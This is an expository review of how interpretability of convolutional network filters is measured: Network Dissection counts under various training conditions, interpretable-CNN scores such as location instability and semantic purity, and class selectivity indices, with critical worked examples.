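To compare training conditions, Bau and colleagues varied one thing at a time in the training of their Places205 AlexNet. They trained it three more times from new random weights. They also trained one version without dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, and another with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each filter's activations so that they have a standard mean and spread over every batch of training images.

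| Variant | Accuracy | Detectors in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Three new random seeds | about 50.0% each | similar numbers, both in total and unique |
| No dropout | 49.2% | more for textures, fewer for objects |
| Batch normalisation | 50.5% | clearly fewer |

The agreement between seeds matters for every other comparison because it suggests that the number of detectors reflects the training method rather than luck. *Concept-Monitor* (Khan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) measured the variation between runs using CLIP-Dissect, so its counts are not comparable with those of Network Dissection. In a late layer of networks trained on part of Places365, it reports 106 ± 4 interpretable filters for a ResNet-18 and 544 ± 41 for a ResNet-50, variations of about 4% and 8%. If Network Dissection behaves similarly, a difference of a few percent between two single runs is not evidence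 that the training methods differ.

The dropout result is harder to judge because it comes from a single network. Without dropout, that network had fewer object detectors and more texture detectors, so whether it was less interpretable depends on which kind one cares about more.

Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps. At 256 images per step, this is 2.56 million images, or just over one pass through Places205. Bau and colleagues saw no evidence that filters in the last layer became texture or material detectors before becoming object detectors. But some individual filters did change label. Zhou and colleagues followed six filters and found two that matched "road" before one became a "car" detector and the other an "airplane" detector. Another was already detecting snowy mountains at step 2,446.

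Khan and colleagues describe a different course in their ResNet-18. After one pass through the training images, the filters of the last layers mostly matched lines, patterns and textures, and there were no object or scene detectors until later. They report the same progression when they score the filters with Network Dissection. The two accounts may be compatible, because Khan and colleagues used only 365,000 images, so their first snapshot comes after about 1,400 steps, well before Bau and colleagues saw object detectors emerge. But the architectures also differ, and neither group checked whether that explains the different results.

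### Scenes, objects and tasks without labels

Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than networks of the same architecture trained on ImageNet. Bau and colleagues give the same explanation as the 2014 hand-labelling study, that scenes consist of many objects, so detecting objects helps a scene classifier. This is plausible, but the counting method may also contribute to the difference. ImageNet has many dog breeds among its classes, while Broden has the label "dog", so thirty filters for different breeds would count as one unique detector.

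The contrast was larger with self-supervised training, in which the correct answers come from the images themselves and not from human labels. A network may have to colour in a grey photograph, put shuffled pieces of a picture back in order, or predict the sound that goes with a video frame. Zhou and colleagues scored twelve such networks, all but one based on AlexNet. The networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors, and none had as many unique detectors as an AlexNet trained on Places365.

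The details fit the idea that filters detect what the task requires. The network that coloured in photographs was given only grey images, and it had almost no colour detectors. The network trained on sound had some detectors for objects and parts, perhaps because people and cars make recognisable noises. The puzzle network had detectors for heads. Zhou and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 to write captions for photographs, and many object detectors emerged, so training doesn't need class labels to produce them.

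The self-supervised networks may still represent these concepts, even though they have few detectors. When Fong and Vedaldi applied Net2Vec to five of these networks, using a learned combination of filters instead of the best single filter improved the results five- to sixfold, compared with two- to fourfold in networks trained on labels. Self-supervised networks therefore seem to spread concepts over more filters, which reduces the number of detectors more than it reduces the information in the layer.

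These tasks also predate the current form of contrastive training, in which a network learns to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture, so the 2017 ranking of supervised over self-supervised networks may not apply to it. In 2020, Bau and colleagues wrote that many interpretable units appear in both supervised and unsupervised networks of the time. They still saw training networks whose single units match concepts better as an open problem.

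### Fine-tuning

Researchers often take a network trained for one task and continue training it on another. Zhou and colleagues did this with AlexNet in both directions and compared the label of each filter in the last convolutional layer before and after the further training.

| Direction | Filters that kept their concept | Filters that changed |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to Places | 139 of 256 | 117 |
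| Places to ImageNet | 135 of 256 | 121 |

Nearly half the filters changed concept, although the resulting networks were about as accurate as ones trained from scratch. The old and new concepts usually had something in common. In the move from ImageNet to Places, one filter went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and two others went from dogs to horses and cows, which appear in scene categories such as pasture and corral. Among the 117 filters that changed, Zhou and colleagues judged that the old and new concepts shared a shape in 47 cases, a texture in 31, colours in 18 and a type of object in 13. They saw no clear similarity in the remaining eight.

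The number of unique object detectors also changed with the new task. It fell and then rose as the ImageNet network learned scenes, and it declined slowly as the scene network learned ImageNet. Khan and colleagues saw a similar adjustment when they fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-34 on photographs of the retina, where doctors look for small dots and other signs of diabetic damage. Object and scene detectors became rarer, while the number of texture and material detectors stayed the same or grew. Having fewer object detectors need not be a loss for this task, since a retina contains no everyday objects.

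### Architecture and width

By the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer, Zhou and colleagues rank five architectures:

ResNet > DenseNet > VGG > GoogLeNet > AlexNet.

The researchers examined four architectures layer by layer and found that object and scene detectors became more common towards the output in each. From this and the ranking, they conclude that depth favours interpretability.

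If one divides the number of unique detectors by the number of filters, however, VGG comes first. This is partly because Broden has only 1,197 distinct concepts, while the last layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048 channels, so its ratio cannot exceed 1,197/2,048 = 0.58. VGG-16, with 512 channels, could in theory reach 1. The plain count instead favours wide layers, because they have more chances to match a concept. Zhou and colleagues prefer the count because it measures how many different concepts a layer covers, but they acknowledge that it may favour large networks.

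The size of the feature maps may also affect the ranking. GoogLeNet's last layer has 7×7 maps, while VGG's has 14×14, and coarse maps make it hard to match an outline. In Fong and Vedaldi's segmentation tests, GoogLeNet's last layer did worse than VGG's, but an earlier GoogLeNet layer with 14×14 maps did better. GoogLeNet may therefore rank below VGG because of the choice of layer. ResNet-152 came first despite 7×7 maps in its last layer, so resolution cannot explain the whole ranking.

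To study width by itself, Bau and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 filters and trained the network on Places365. Its accuracy was half a percentage point lower than the standard AlexNet's, but it had many more detectors in total and many more unique ones. Further increases to 1,024 and 2,048 filters did not add many unique detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that separating more would not help it classify scenes.

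The networks with 256 and 768 filters differ in more than width, though. The wider one also replaces AlexNet's fully connected layers with a step that averages each feature map into one number before the final classification. This could itself encourage filters to detect whole concepts, because little processing remains after them. A network with 256 filters and the same averaging step would have separated the two effects. The levelling-off between 768 and 2,048 filters doesn't have this problem if all the wide versions shared the new design. When the number of unique detectors stays the same, a layer of 2,048 filters has only 38% as many per filter as a layer of 768.

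### Does batch normalisation mix up the filters?

The most striking early result on training is that networks trained with batch normalisation have fewer detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation "whitens" the activations, which makes it easy for a network to rotate its axes during training. If so, the effect might resemble that of the random rotation that removed 80% of unique detectors.

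The mechanism is doubtful. Whitening in the strict sense also removes correlations between filters, but standard batch normalisation treats each filter separately:

x → γ(x − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the mean and spread of that filter's activations over the batch, and γ and β are learned numbers. The formula is applied to each filter separately. Godfrey and colleagues show that batch normalisation gives a network with ReLU some additional freedom to rescale individual filters, but none to rotate them. Rescaling doesn't change the Network Dissection score, because a filter's threshold moves with its activations and the top 0.5% remain the same. If batch normalisation lowers the score, it must do so by changing which weights the network learns.

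Evidence from larger networks also counts against the rotation explanation. Godfrey and colleagues rotated a ResNet-50, which uses batch normalisation, and it lost detectors. If batch normalisation had already randomly rotated its axes, another rotation should have made little difference.

ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, which have the most unique detectors in Zhou and colleagues' ranking, also use batch normalisation, so it does not always leave a network with few detectors. It may still reduce the number, because these networks are also deeper and wider than AlexNet and might have had even more detectors without it. The original finding is best read as a result about one AlexNet trained on Places205. Generalising it would require training several architectures with and without batch normalisation, using several seeds for each.

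### Adversarial training, pruning and a diversity term

Adversarial training trains a network on images with small alterations designed to fool it, so that it learns to resist them. Khan and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. The standard network classified 94.3% of unaltered images correctly, and the adversarially trained network 83.4%. Under attack, the adversarially trained network had 50.0% accuracy, while the standard network's accuracy was close to zero.

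In a late layer, CLIP-Dissect labelled 30 filters of the adversarially trained (robust) network as colour detectors, compared with two in the standard network. The robust network had fewer detectors for objects, scenes and parts. It had 1 filter for dogs, 3 for cars and 3 for cats, while the standard network had 15, 11 and 10. Khan and colleagues saw the same pattern in several trained models. They explain that the attacks easily disturb the fine detail that object detectors rely on, whereas colour is more resilient. Alternatively, the robust network may still represent cats and cars but spread them over many filters, as the self-supervised networks seem to do. A test like Net2Vec could distinguish between these explanations.

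The same study found that filters can count as detectors without trained weights. Khan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, removed 40% of its weights, reset the rest to their random starting values, and repeated this several times. They counted the interpretable filters after each reset, when training had affected only which weights were removed. The number grew as pruning went on, and some filters that had matched no concept became colour detectors.

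Khan and colleagues also tried to increase interpretability directly. They added a term to the training objective that penalises the network when a concept on a list has no filter close to it. The anchor distance in the table is the average distance from a concept to its nearest filter, so a lower value means the filters cover the list better.

| Network | Accuracy | Interpretable filters | Anchor distance |
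|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 47.5% | 106 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, with the term | 48.3% | 148 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 49.1% | 544 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50, with the term | 49.3% | 361 | 0.27 |

The anchor distance fell in both networks, which was the purpose of the term. The number of interpretable filters rose by 39% in ResNet-18 but fell by 34% in ResNet-50. Both changes were far larger than the variation between runs. Testing only one of these networks, or reporting only one of these measures, could have led to the opposite conclusion about the method.

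## How is a filter scored for following one object part?

A filter follows one object part if it responds to the same spot on the object across images, such as a bird's neck. Zhang and colleagues proposed a training method that pushes filters towards this behaviour, and called the resulting network an interpretable CNN. They tested it with two scores, part interpretability and location instability. Two years later, in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), Zhang, Wang and colleagues added a third score, semantic purity, and trained more networks to separate the effects of the method's two components.

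### The filter loss and the mask layer

The first component, the filter loss, is an extra term in the training objective that favours feature maps with a single peak on images of one class and no activity on other images. The second component, the mask layer, comes directly after the filters and suppresses activations far from the peak, during training and when the trained network classifies new images. Neither component needs labelled parts, so training determines which part a filter follows.

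The loss compares each n×n feature map x with n² + 1 templates. There is one template for each location μ where the part could be, and one for images without the part. The template for location μ has the values

t_ij = τ · max(1 − β·d_ij/n, −1),

where d_ij is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from cell (i,j) to μ, and τ is a small positive constant. With β = 4, the setting in the 2017 paper, the values are positive up to a quarter of the map's width from μ and reach their minimum at half the width. The template for an absent part is −τ everywhere. A feature map fits a template well if Σ x_ij·t_ij is large, and the likelihood p(x|μ) is proportional to the exponential of this sum. The loss is then

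Loss = −Σ_μ p(μ) Σₓ p(x|μ) log[p(x|μ) / p(x)].

The score is the negative mutual information between feature maps and part locations, so it is low when the feature map clearly indicates which template applies. Zhang and colleagues show that minimising it reduces uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the filter's class and, if it does, where the part is.

A filter's class is the one whose images activate it most on average. For images of that class, the training step uses the template centred on the filter's current peak. For all other images, it uses the template for an absent part, which penalises any activation.

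The two invented cat filters from earlier, one for heads and one for heads and legs, show what each component does. Both have their peak in the upper right cell. Below is the template for that cell, with β = 2 to suit the small grid and without the factor τ, followed by the output of the mask layer:

```
template                 after the mask (both filters)
-0.5   0     0.5   1     0 0 4 9
-1    -0.5   0     0.5   0 0 0 4
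-1    -1    -0.5   0     0 0 0 0
-1    -1    -1    -0.5   0 0 0 0
```

The filter for heads has a fit of 16. The filter for heads and legs has a fit of −0.5, because its activations on the legs fall where the template is negative. The filter loss therefore trains the second filter not to respond to legs. The mask layer multiplies each activation by the template and replaces negative results with zero. The two feature maps are then identical, so a score computed after the mask cannot distinguish the filters, even though the second still responds to legs.

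With β = 4, the mask keeps at most 25 of the 196 cells in each 14×14 map of VGG-16. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16, and added another layer of interpretable filters above it. They left out residual networks because skip connections mix the patterns of different filters in one feature map.

### Datasets with labelled parts

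All three scores were developed on animals, whose flexible bodies make parts hard to locate. Zhang and colleagues used three datasets:

| Dataset | Animals | Part labels | Landmarks for location instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC Part | 6 categories | outlines | head, neck, torso |
| ILSVRC 2013 DET Animal-Part | 30 categories | boxes around heads and legs | head, front legs |
| CUB200-2011 | 200 bird species, treated as one category | centres of 15 parts | head, back, tail |

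A landmark is the centre of a named part. The researchers chose the landmarks that appeared most often in the test images. In most experiments they trained a separate network for each animal category, to tell that animal from everything else, and cropped the images of the animal to its bounding box.

### Part interpretability

Part interpretability is the share of images in which a filter's active region overlaps its best-matching part. It requires outlines of the parts, so Zhang and colleagues computed it only on VOC Part. They first merged small parts into larger ones, which gave birds four parts: the head with beak and eyes, the torso with neck and wings, the legs, and the tail. Cats and dogs have five, because their front and back legs count separately. Cows, horses and sheep have the same parts as cats and dogs, except the tail.

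As in Network Dissection, the active region of a filter f comes from its top 0.5% of activations. However, Zhang and colleagues compute a separate IoU for each image that contains part k, and they count the part as detected in that image if the IoU exceeds 0.2. P(f,k) is the share of these images in which f detects the part. The filter's score is its highest P(f,k) over all parts, and the layer's score is the average over its filters.

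Suppose a filter passes the cut-off for the head in 70 of 100 cat images, for the front legs in 48 of the 80 images that show them, and for the tail in 2 of 50. The three shares are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.04, and the filter's score is the highest of these, 0.70. Its strong response to legs does not affect the score, although the training method was designed to remove this kind of mixture. The cut-off does not rule out mixtures either. If a head and a pair of legs have the same area and the active region covers both exactly, the IoU with each is 0.5, which passes. A region that covers the whole part can be almost five times as large as the part and still pass.

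Zhang and colleagues call the 0.2 cut-off much stricter than the 0.04 in Network Dissection, but the two are not directly comparable because the 0.04 applies to an IoU pooled over all images. A survey from the same group, *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018), gives the same image-by-image formula with a cut-off of 0.04.

The spread of a filter's activity across images also affects the score. In a 14×14 map, the top 0.5% is about one cell per image on average, so a threshold set on 100 images leaves about 98 active cells among them. If these cells fall in 98 different images, the score can reach 0.98. If they form clusters of seven, only 14 images have an active region, so the score cannot exceed 0.14 however well the clusters match the part. The mask layer weakens the cells around a peak, which thins out such clusters and can raise the score without changing what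 the filter responds to.

These are the averages for networks trained on one animal at a time:

| Network | Ordinary | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 |

The score rose in 23 of the 24 pairings of a network with an animal. It fell only for VGG-S on sheep, from 0.287 to 0.251. In a VGG-16 trained to tell all six animals apart, it rose from 0.723 to 0.897.

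These increases are large, but they do not show that the filter loss caused them. The interpretable networks have an additional layer, and their scores come from feature maps after the mask, while ordinary networks are scored on unmasked maps. Part of the increase from 0.495 to 0.770 could therefore come from the mask deleting activations. Measuring how much would require the same score for a network with an extra ordinary layer and for one with the mask alone. Zhang and colleagues report location instability for both, but not part interpretability.

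Zhang and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the score. First, filters are trained without part labels, so they may not match a named part. A filter may respond to the head and neck together, or to the place where the torso meets the tail, so the researchers chose a fairly loose cut-off. Second, the size of the active region is uncertain, because existing methods only estimate how much of the image an activation depends on. For this score, the researchers drew a disc around each active cell. Each image has only about one such cell, so the size of the disc largely determines the size of the region and thus the IoU.

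The average over filters also doesn't measure how many different parts the filters follow. Zhang and colleagues labeled the filters of their interpretable CNNs by hand and found that 75% of those in the horse network followed the torso. In the cat network, 56% followed the eyes and 33% the nose and mouth. A layer in which every filter followed the torso perfectly would get the highest possible part interpretability, but its count of unique detectors would be 1.

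### Location instability

Location instability avoids the problem of outlines by reducing each feature map to the position of its peak. If a filter always responds to the shoulder, its peak should stay at about the same distance from the head. The score measures how much that distance varies, so a lower score is better.

For image I and landmark k, let p_k be the position of the landmark and p̂ the centre of the receptive field of the filter's most active cell. The distance, as a fraction of the diagonal of an image with width w and height h, is

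d(I,k) = ‖p_k − p̂‖ / √(w² + h²).

D(f,k) is the standard deviation of d(I,k) over the 100 images that contain the landmark and activate the filter most. The filter's score is the average of D(f,k) over all landmarks, and the layer's score is the average of its filters' scores.

Here are two invented filters, with one landmark and three images in place of a hundred:

| | Distances to the head | Mean | Standard deviation |
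|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.20, 0.22, 0.18 | 0.20 | √[(0² + 0.02² + 0.02²)/3] ≈ 0.016 |
| Filter B | 0.05, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.18 | √[(0.133² + 0.217² + 0.083²)/3] ≈ 0.155 |

Filter A probably follows one part. Filter B's peak is slightly closer to the head on average, but it moves around. The mean distance is not part of the score because a filter may follow a part that is far from any landmark.

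The score first appeared in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph* (2017), which used only the top 20 images per filter and the 500 most active filters. VGG-16's filters scored 0.140 on the bird dataset this way. Zhang and colleagues later found 0.137 with 100 images and all filters in the last layer, so the number of images and the selection of filters seem to matter little for ordinary networks.

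According to Zhang and colleagues, location instability has two advantages over part interpretability. It depends only on the centre of a receptive field, not on its estimated size, and it allows a filter to follow an unnamed part, such as half of the head. However, it assumes a fairly rigid body. The researchers give the example of a snake, whose head and tail cannot serve as landmarks because the distance between its parts changes whenever it moves. A filter that perfectly followed the middle of the snake would get a poor score. The same must be true, to a lesser degree, of a cat that is curled up in one picture and stretched out in the next.

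The score also uses only the highest point of each map. The two cat filters have the same peak, so the second filter's response to legs does not affect the score. A filter that peaked on the head in its top 100 images and on the legs in all others would also look stable.

### A distance has no direction

A filter's peak can move around a landmark without changing its distance from it. If the peak is to the left of the head in one image, above it in the next and to the right in a third, the deviation is still zero as long as the peak is equally far from the head in all three.

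A second landmark narrows the position to two points, because two circles cross at most twice. The two points are mirror images across the line through the landmarks. A third landmark removes the ambiguity only if it is off that line. The Animal-Part dataset has two landmarks, so the ambiguity always remains. VOC Part has three, but in an animal seen from the front, the centres of the head, neck and torso all lie close to the midline. The left and right eyes are then equally far from each landmark. A filter that switched between them would have low location instability, although Zhang and colleagues want separate filters for the two eyes. Comparing the horizontal and vertical offsets from a landmark, instead of the distance, would reveal the switch.

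The score also depends on how far the part is from the landmark. Suppose the peak scatters evenly around its average position, with a standard deviation of σ in each direction. The standard deviation of its distance from a landmark is then about σ if the landmark is far away, but only 0.66σ if the landmark is at the average position. Filters that follow the head therefore have a slight advantage, since the head is a landmark in all three datasets.

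A filter that follows nothing, whose peak is equally likely to fall anywhere in a square image, would have a location instability of 0.138 if the landmark were always on the vertical midline a quarter of the way down, and 0.101 if it were always at the centre. The ordinary VGG-16 scores 0.139 on VOC Part, which is not far from chance. Ordinary filters may still do better than chance, because real landmarks move between images, which would make the random values somewhat higher.

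A filter can also appear to follow a part when it does not. If its peak is always in the same cell, whatever the image shows, its location instability depends only on how much the landmarks move. Cropping the animals to their bounding boxes keeps that movement small, so the instability could be low. Cropping the same test images in several different ways would reveal this, because the peak of a filter that follows a part would move with the animal.

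### Which component lowers the instability?

Zhang and colleagues compared up to four versions of VGG-16. One was the original network, and another had an ordinary layer added to match the depth of the interpretable CNN. The other two had the mask layers, one with the filter loss and one without. In the table, the "inserted layer" is the new layer at the top, and the "first interpretable layer" is the one below it, which was the original network's last convolutional layer.

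| Layer scored | Dataset | Original | Extra ordinary layer | Mask only | Mask and filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted layer | VOC Part | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Inserted layer | Animal-Part | 0.144 | 0.121 | – | 0.085 |
| Inserted layer | CUB200-2011 | 0.137 | 0.097 | – | 0.076 |
| First interpretable layer | VOC Part | – | 0.139 | 0.134 | 0.126 |
| First interpretable layer | Animal-Part | – | 0.142 | 0.136 | 0.118 |

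(The figure for the original network comes from its own last convolutional layer, since it has no inserted one.)

On VOC Part, the whole method lowers the score from 0.139 to 0.096. In an image 224 pixels wide and high, the typical variation in distance falls from about 44 pixels to 30. Just adding an ordinary layer to the original network produces a third of this improvement, and two thirds of the improvement on the bird dataset. The 2017 paper's main tables compared interpretable CNNs only with the original networks, so they make the method look more effective than it is.

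The rest of the improvement on VOC Part comes with the mask. Adding the filter loss worsens the score from 0.094 to 0.096. In the other three networks, the loss lowers the score by 0.001 or 0.002. Differences this small between single networks are not good evidence that the loss helps or hurts, and its effect varies between animals. In VGG-16, it raises the instability for cats from 0.087 to 0.098 and lowers it for dogs from 0.078 to 0.074.

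In the first interpretable layer, however, the filter loss does help. It accounts for 0.008 of the total fall of 0.013 in the score on VOC Part, and for 0.018 of 0.024 on Animal-Part. On Animal-Part, the score was lower with the loss than without it for all 30 animals, though the difference was very small for some, such as lobsters (0.118 with the loss and 0.120 without).

Zhang and colleagues do not explain why the two layers differ, but the position of the masks suggests a reason. In the first interpretable layer, the mask cannot move a filter's peak, because the template is highest where the activation is highest, so their product is highest there too. Unlike the filter loss, which acts on the weights directly, the mask can change this layer's score only indirectly, by changing which weights the network learns, so its effect is small.

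The inserted layer, by contrast, receives feature maps that the first mask has cleared except for a small area around each peak. Its filters are 3×3 cells, so apart from a constant bias they can only respond within one cell of those areas. This restricts where their peaks can be, with or without the filter loss, and would explain why the loss has so little left to improve. Removing only the first mask and scoring the inserted layer again would test this explanation.

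The peaks of the inserted layer do stay closer to a constant distance from the landmarks, but its location instability is mostly evidence about the masks below that layer, and hardly about the filter loss. In the first interpretable layer, where the loss has a measurable effect, the location instability of 0.126 on VOC Part is still close to that of an ordinary network.

The method also makes the network less accurate when it has to recognise a single animal. Zhang and colleagues report that VGG-16's accuracy on VOC Part fell from 98.7% to 95.4%, so its error rate more than tripled. When the network had to tell six animals apart, accuracy rose from 89.7% to 91.6%. The researchers suggest that clearer filters early in training may make later learning easier, but they did not test this.

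### Semantic purity

Semantic purity is the share of a filter's total activation that falls inside the area kept by the mask:

purity = (activation where the template is positive) / (all activation).

Zhang and colleagues compute purity before the mask layer, so it can reveal responses that the mask would hide. In the cat example, the template is positive in three cells, where each filter's activations add up to 9 + 8 + 8 = 25. All activations add up to 35 for the first filter and 55 for the second, so their purities are 25/35 = 0.71 and 25/55 = 0.45. If the other two scores are computed after the mask, only purity distinguishes the two filters.

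Here the filter loss makes a clear difference. These are the results for VOC Part, where both versions have the mask layer:

| Network | Without the filter loss | With the filter loss |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.370 | 0.566 |
| VGG-M | 0.253 | 0.465 |
| VGG-S | 0.217 | 0.406 |

The results on Animal-Part are similar, and purity for VGG-16 rises from 0.372 to 0.595. For comparison, a map with the same activation in every cell would have a purity of at most 25/196 = 0.13 with β = 4. Even with the loss, just over 40% of the activation in VGG-16 lies outside the area around the peak.

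The result confirms that the loss concentrates activations, as its templates directly encourage. It is weaker evidence that the filters have clearer meanings. Semantic purity is computed without labels, so a filter with one sharp peak on the head in one image and on the tail in the next has a purity of 1. A filter that covers a horse's entire torso may have a low purity because the torso is larger than the mask.

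The formula adds up the activations of all filters before dividing, so a few very active filters can dominate the result. In the 2019 experiments, β changed during training. If it ended at different values in the two versions, their masks would have different sizes and their purities would not be strictly comparable.

An earlier score with almost the same name relied on human judgement. *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph* defines "purity of part semantics" as the share of a filter's top responses that people judged to show the same object part. The filter that alternates between head and tail would score lower under this definition, so results for the two scores should not be mixed.

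The filter loss also increases the difference between a filter's response to its own class and its response to other images. Zhang and colleagues took the highest activation in each feature map and averaged it separately over the two groups of images. In a VGG-16 trained with six separate yes-or-no outputs, the averages were 948.9 for the filter's own class and 81.5 for other images with the loss, compared with 40.5 and 12.9 without it. The ratio between them rose from about 3 to nearly 12, but in VGG-S it rose only from 2.3 to 3.1.

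Later papers disagree about whether this makes the filters class-specific. *FICNN* (2023), a survey, says the loss ties each filter to a distinct part of a class. *PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) says that interpretable CNNs learn without regard to class and therefore do not have class-specific filters. Its description of the training seems wrong, since the loss uses the image's class to choose between the templates. But with a ratio of 3, as in VGG-S, a filter still responds considerably to other classes, so the conclusion that filters are not class-specific may hold in practice.

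### Parts that are not round

The template is highest at one cell and falls off equally in all directions, which suits compact parts such as heads. In *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) object that interpretable CNNs can only represent parts in "ball-like areas", and that the scores of Zhang and colleagues share this restriction. A filter for the sky, for example, has no meaningful peak and no stable distance to any landmark. Quanshi Zhang co-wrote both papers, so the group is partly revising its own work. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) describes the newer method as extending the older one to regions without a clear structure.

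Shen and colleagues replace the peak with the whole active region. For each filter they compute the share P_j of its active area that lies on concept j, such as head, torso, legs or background, over all test images. The inconsistency of the filter is the entropy

H = −Σ_j P_j log P_j.

If the entire active area is on heads, H is 0. If half is on heads and half on legs, H is log 2 ≈ 0.69. Unlike part interpretability, this score gets worse when a filter responds to a second part as well as the first.

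A network could achieve low inconsistency by responding only to a few easy spots, so Shen and colleagues also measure diversity, the share of the image's pixels that at least a fifth of the filters cover. They vary the activation threshold to compare networks at equal diversity. Their networks were more consistent than interpretable CNNs, whose filters covered such small areas that the networks sometimes could not reach high diversity.

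They also added a baseline that the earlier tests lacked by shuffling an ordinary network's feature maps between images, so that each map was scored on a picture unrelated to it. The ordinary filters were hardly more consistent than this baseline, which agrees with the near-random location instability of the ordinary VGG-16. However, the entropy depends on where the boundaries between labeled parts are placed. A filter that always responds where the head meets the torso would have half its area on each, and so the same H of 0.69 as a filter that responds equally to heads and legs.

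## How is a filter scored for responding to one class, and does that predict its importance?

A class score measures how much more strongly a filter responds to images of one output class than to images of the others. Computing it requires only the class labels that a classification dataset already has, not outlines of concepts or landmarks on animals. A high score indicates what activates the filter, but the network's answers may not depend on that filter. To test whether they do, researchers have removed filters from trained networks and trained other networks whose filters are more or less class-specific than usual.

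### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted the class selectivity index from neuroscience. They average each feature map, after the ReLU, into one number per image, and then average these numbers over the test images of each class. If μ_max is the highest class mean and μ_rest is the mean over all other classes,

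selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

A filter with a mean activation of 4 for cats and 1 for all other classes scores (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. The index is 0 if all classes activate the filter equally and 1 if only one class activates it.

Multiplying all activations by the same number doesn't change the index, since means of 40 and 10 also give 0.6. But adding 10 to every activation changes the means to 14 and 11 and lowers the index to 3/25 = 0.12, although the filter distinguishes cats from other images just as well.

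*UnAct* (2026), a method for making a network forget one class, still uses the index, but puts the class to be forgotten in place of the class that activates the filter most. A negative value then means that the filter responds more strongly to the other classes.

### Top images and mutual information

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, use only the N = 100 images that activate a filter most. They count the number M of different classes among them and compute

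γ = (N − M) / (N − 1).

γ is 1 if all 100 images come from one class and 0 if they come from 100 different classes. The general definition can leave out classes that contribute little activation, but the researchers counted every class in their experiments. As a result, 81 ladybird images plus one image from each of 19 other classes give the same γ, 0.81, as five images from each of 20 classes.

In VGG-M trained on ImageNet, more than half the filters in the fifth (and last) convolutional layer had a γ above 0.6, so their top images came from fewer than about 40 of the 1,000 classes. In the third layer, only about 5% of filters were fairly selective. Morcos and colleagues' index is also higher in layers closer to the output.

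Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For each filter k and class c, they estimate the mutual information I between the filter's mean activation a_k and whether the image belongs to the class. They keep the highest value for each filter and average over the layer:

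mutual information score = mean_k max_c I(a_k ; y = c).

With ten equally common classes, the score cannot exceed 0.1·ln 10 + 0.9·ln(10/9) = 0.325.

The three measures can disagree considerably. Here are four invented filters in a network with ten classes, assuming that a filter responds identically to all images of a class:

| Mean activations | Class selectivity index | γ from top 100 images | Mutual information with best class |
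|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for one class, 0 for nine | 1 | 1 | 0.325 |
| 4 for one class, 1 for nine | 0.60 | 1 | 0.325 |
| 4 for five classes, 0 for five | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.075 |
| 0 for one class, 4 for nine | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.325 |

The last filter responds to every class except one. It has the maximum mutual information, because a lack of response identifies that class perfectly, but its class selectivity index is close to zero. The values of γ are all high because γ cannot fall below 0.91 with only ten classes.

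### Clean detectors with low scores

The third filter in the table could be a detector for stripes in a dataset where half the classes are striped. It has a clear meaning and ignores everything else, but its index is lower than that of the second filter, which responds a little to every image. A perfect wheel detector would also fall short of 1 if both cars and trucks activated it. For a filter that is equally active for k of C classes and silent for the rest, the index is

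(C − k) / (C + k − 2).

With two out of ten classes, this gives 0.8.

When there are many classes, the index can also be high for a filter that responds to several of them. A polysemantic filter that responds equally to three unrelated classes out of 1,000 scores 0.996, and a wheel detector that responds equally to 50 of the 1,000 scores 0.91. The same kind of filter can therefore get very different scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a high score on ImageNet does not mean that a filter responds to only one class.

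Class scores also cannot distinguish parts of the same class. The filter for cat heads and the filter for cat heads and legs both have an index of 1 if only cats activate them. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a filter with a little information about every class gets a low index, so they repeated their analyses with mutual information, which should also detect filters with information about several classes.

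### Gates that assign filters to classes

Liang and colleagues also proposed a training method that makes filters class-specific. It adds a table of gates G, with a number between 0 and 1 for every pair of a class and a filter. In some passes through the training images, the network multiplies each feature map of its last convolutional layer by the gate for the image's correct class. A gate of 0 blocks the filter, so the network has to recognise the image from the filters that remain open. In the other passes, the network trains normally. Together, the two kinds of pass minimise

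CE + λ₁·CE_gated + λ₂·d(‖G‖₁, g).

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong answers, and CE_gated is the same penalty with the gates in place. The last term penalises the sum of all gates if it exceeds a limit g. Every filter must have at least one fully open gate, but similar classes may share a filter. Training determines which filters serve which classes. The trained network runs without gates, because choosing the right ones would require knowing the input's class.

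| Network | Training | Accuracy | Mutual information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 91.69% | 0.1119 |
| | With gates | 91.92% | 0.1603 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Standard | 69.76% | 0.5514 |
| | With gates | 67.84% | 0.6259 |

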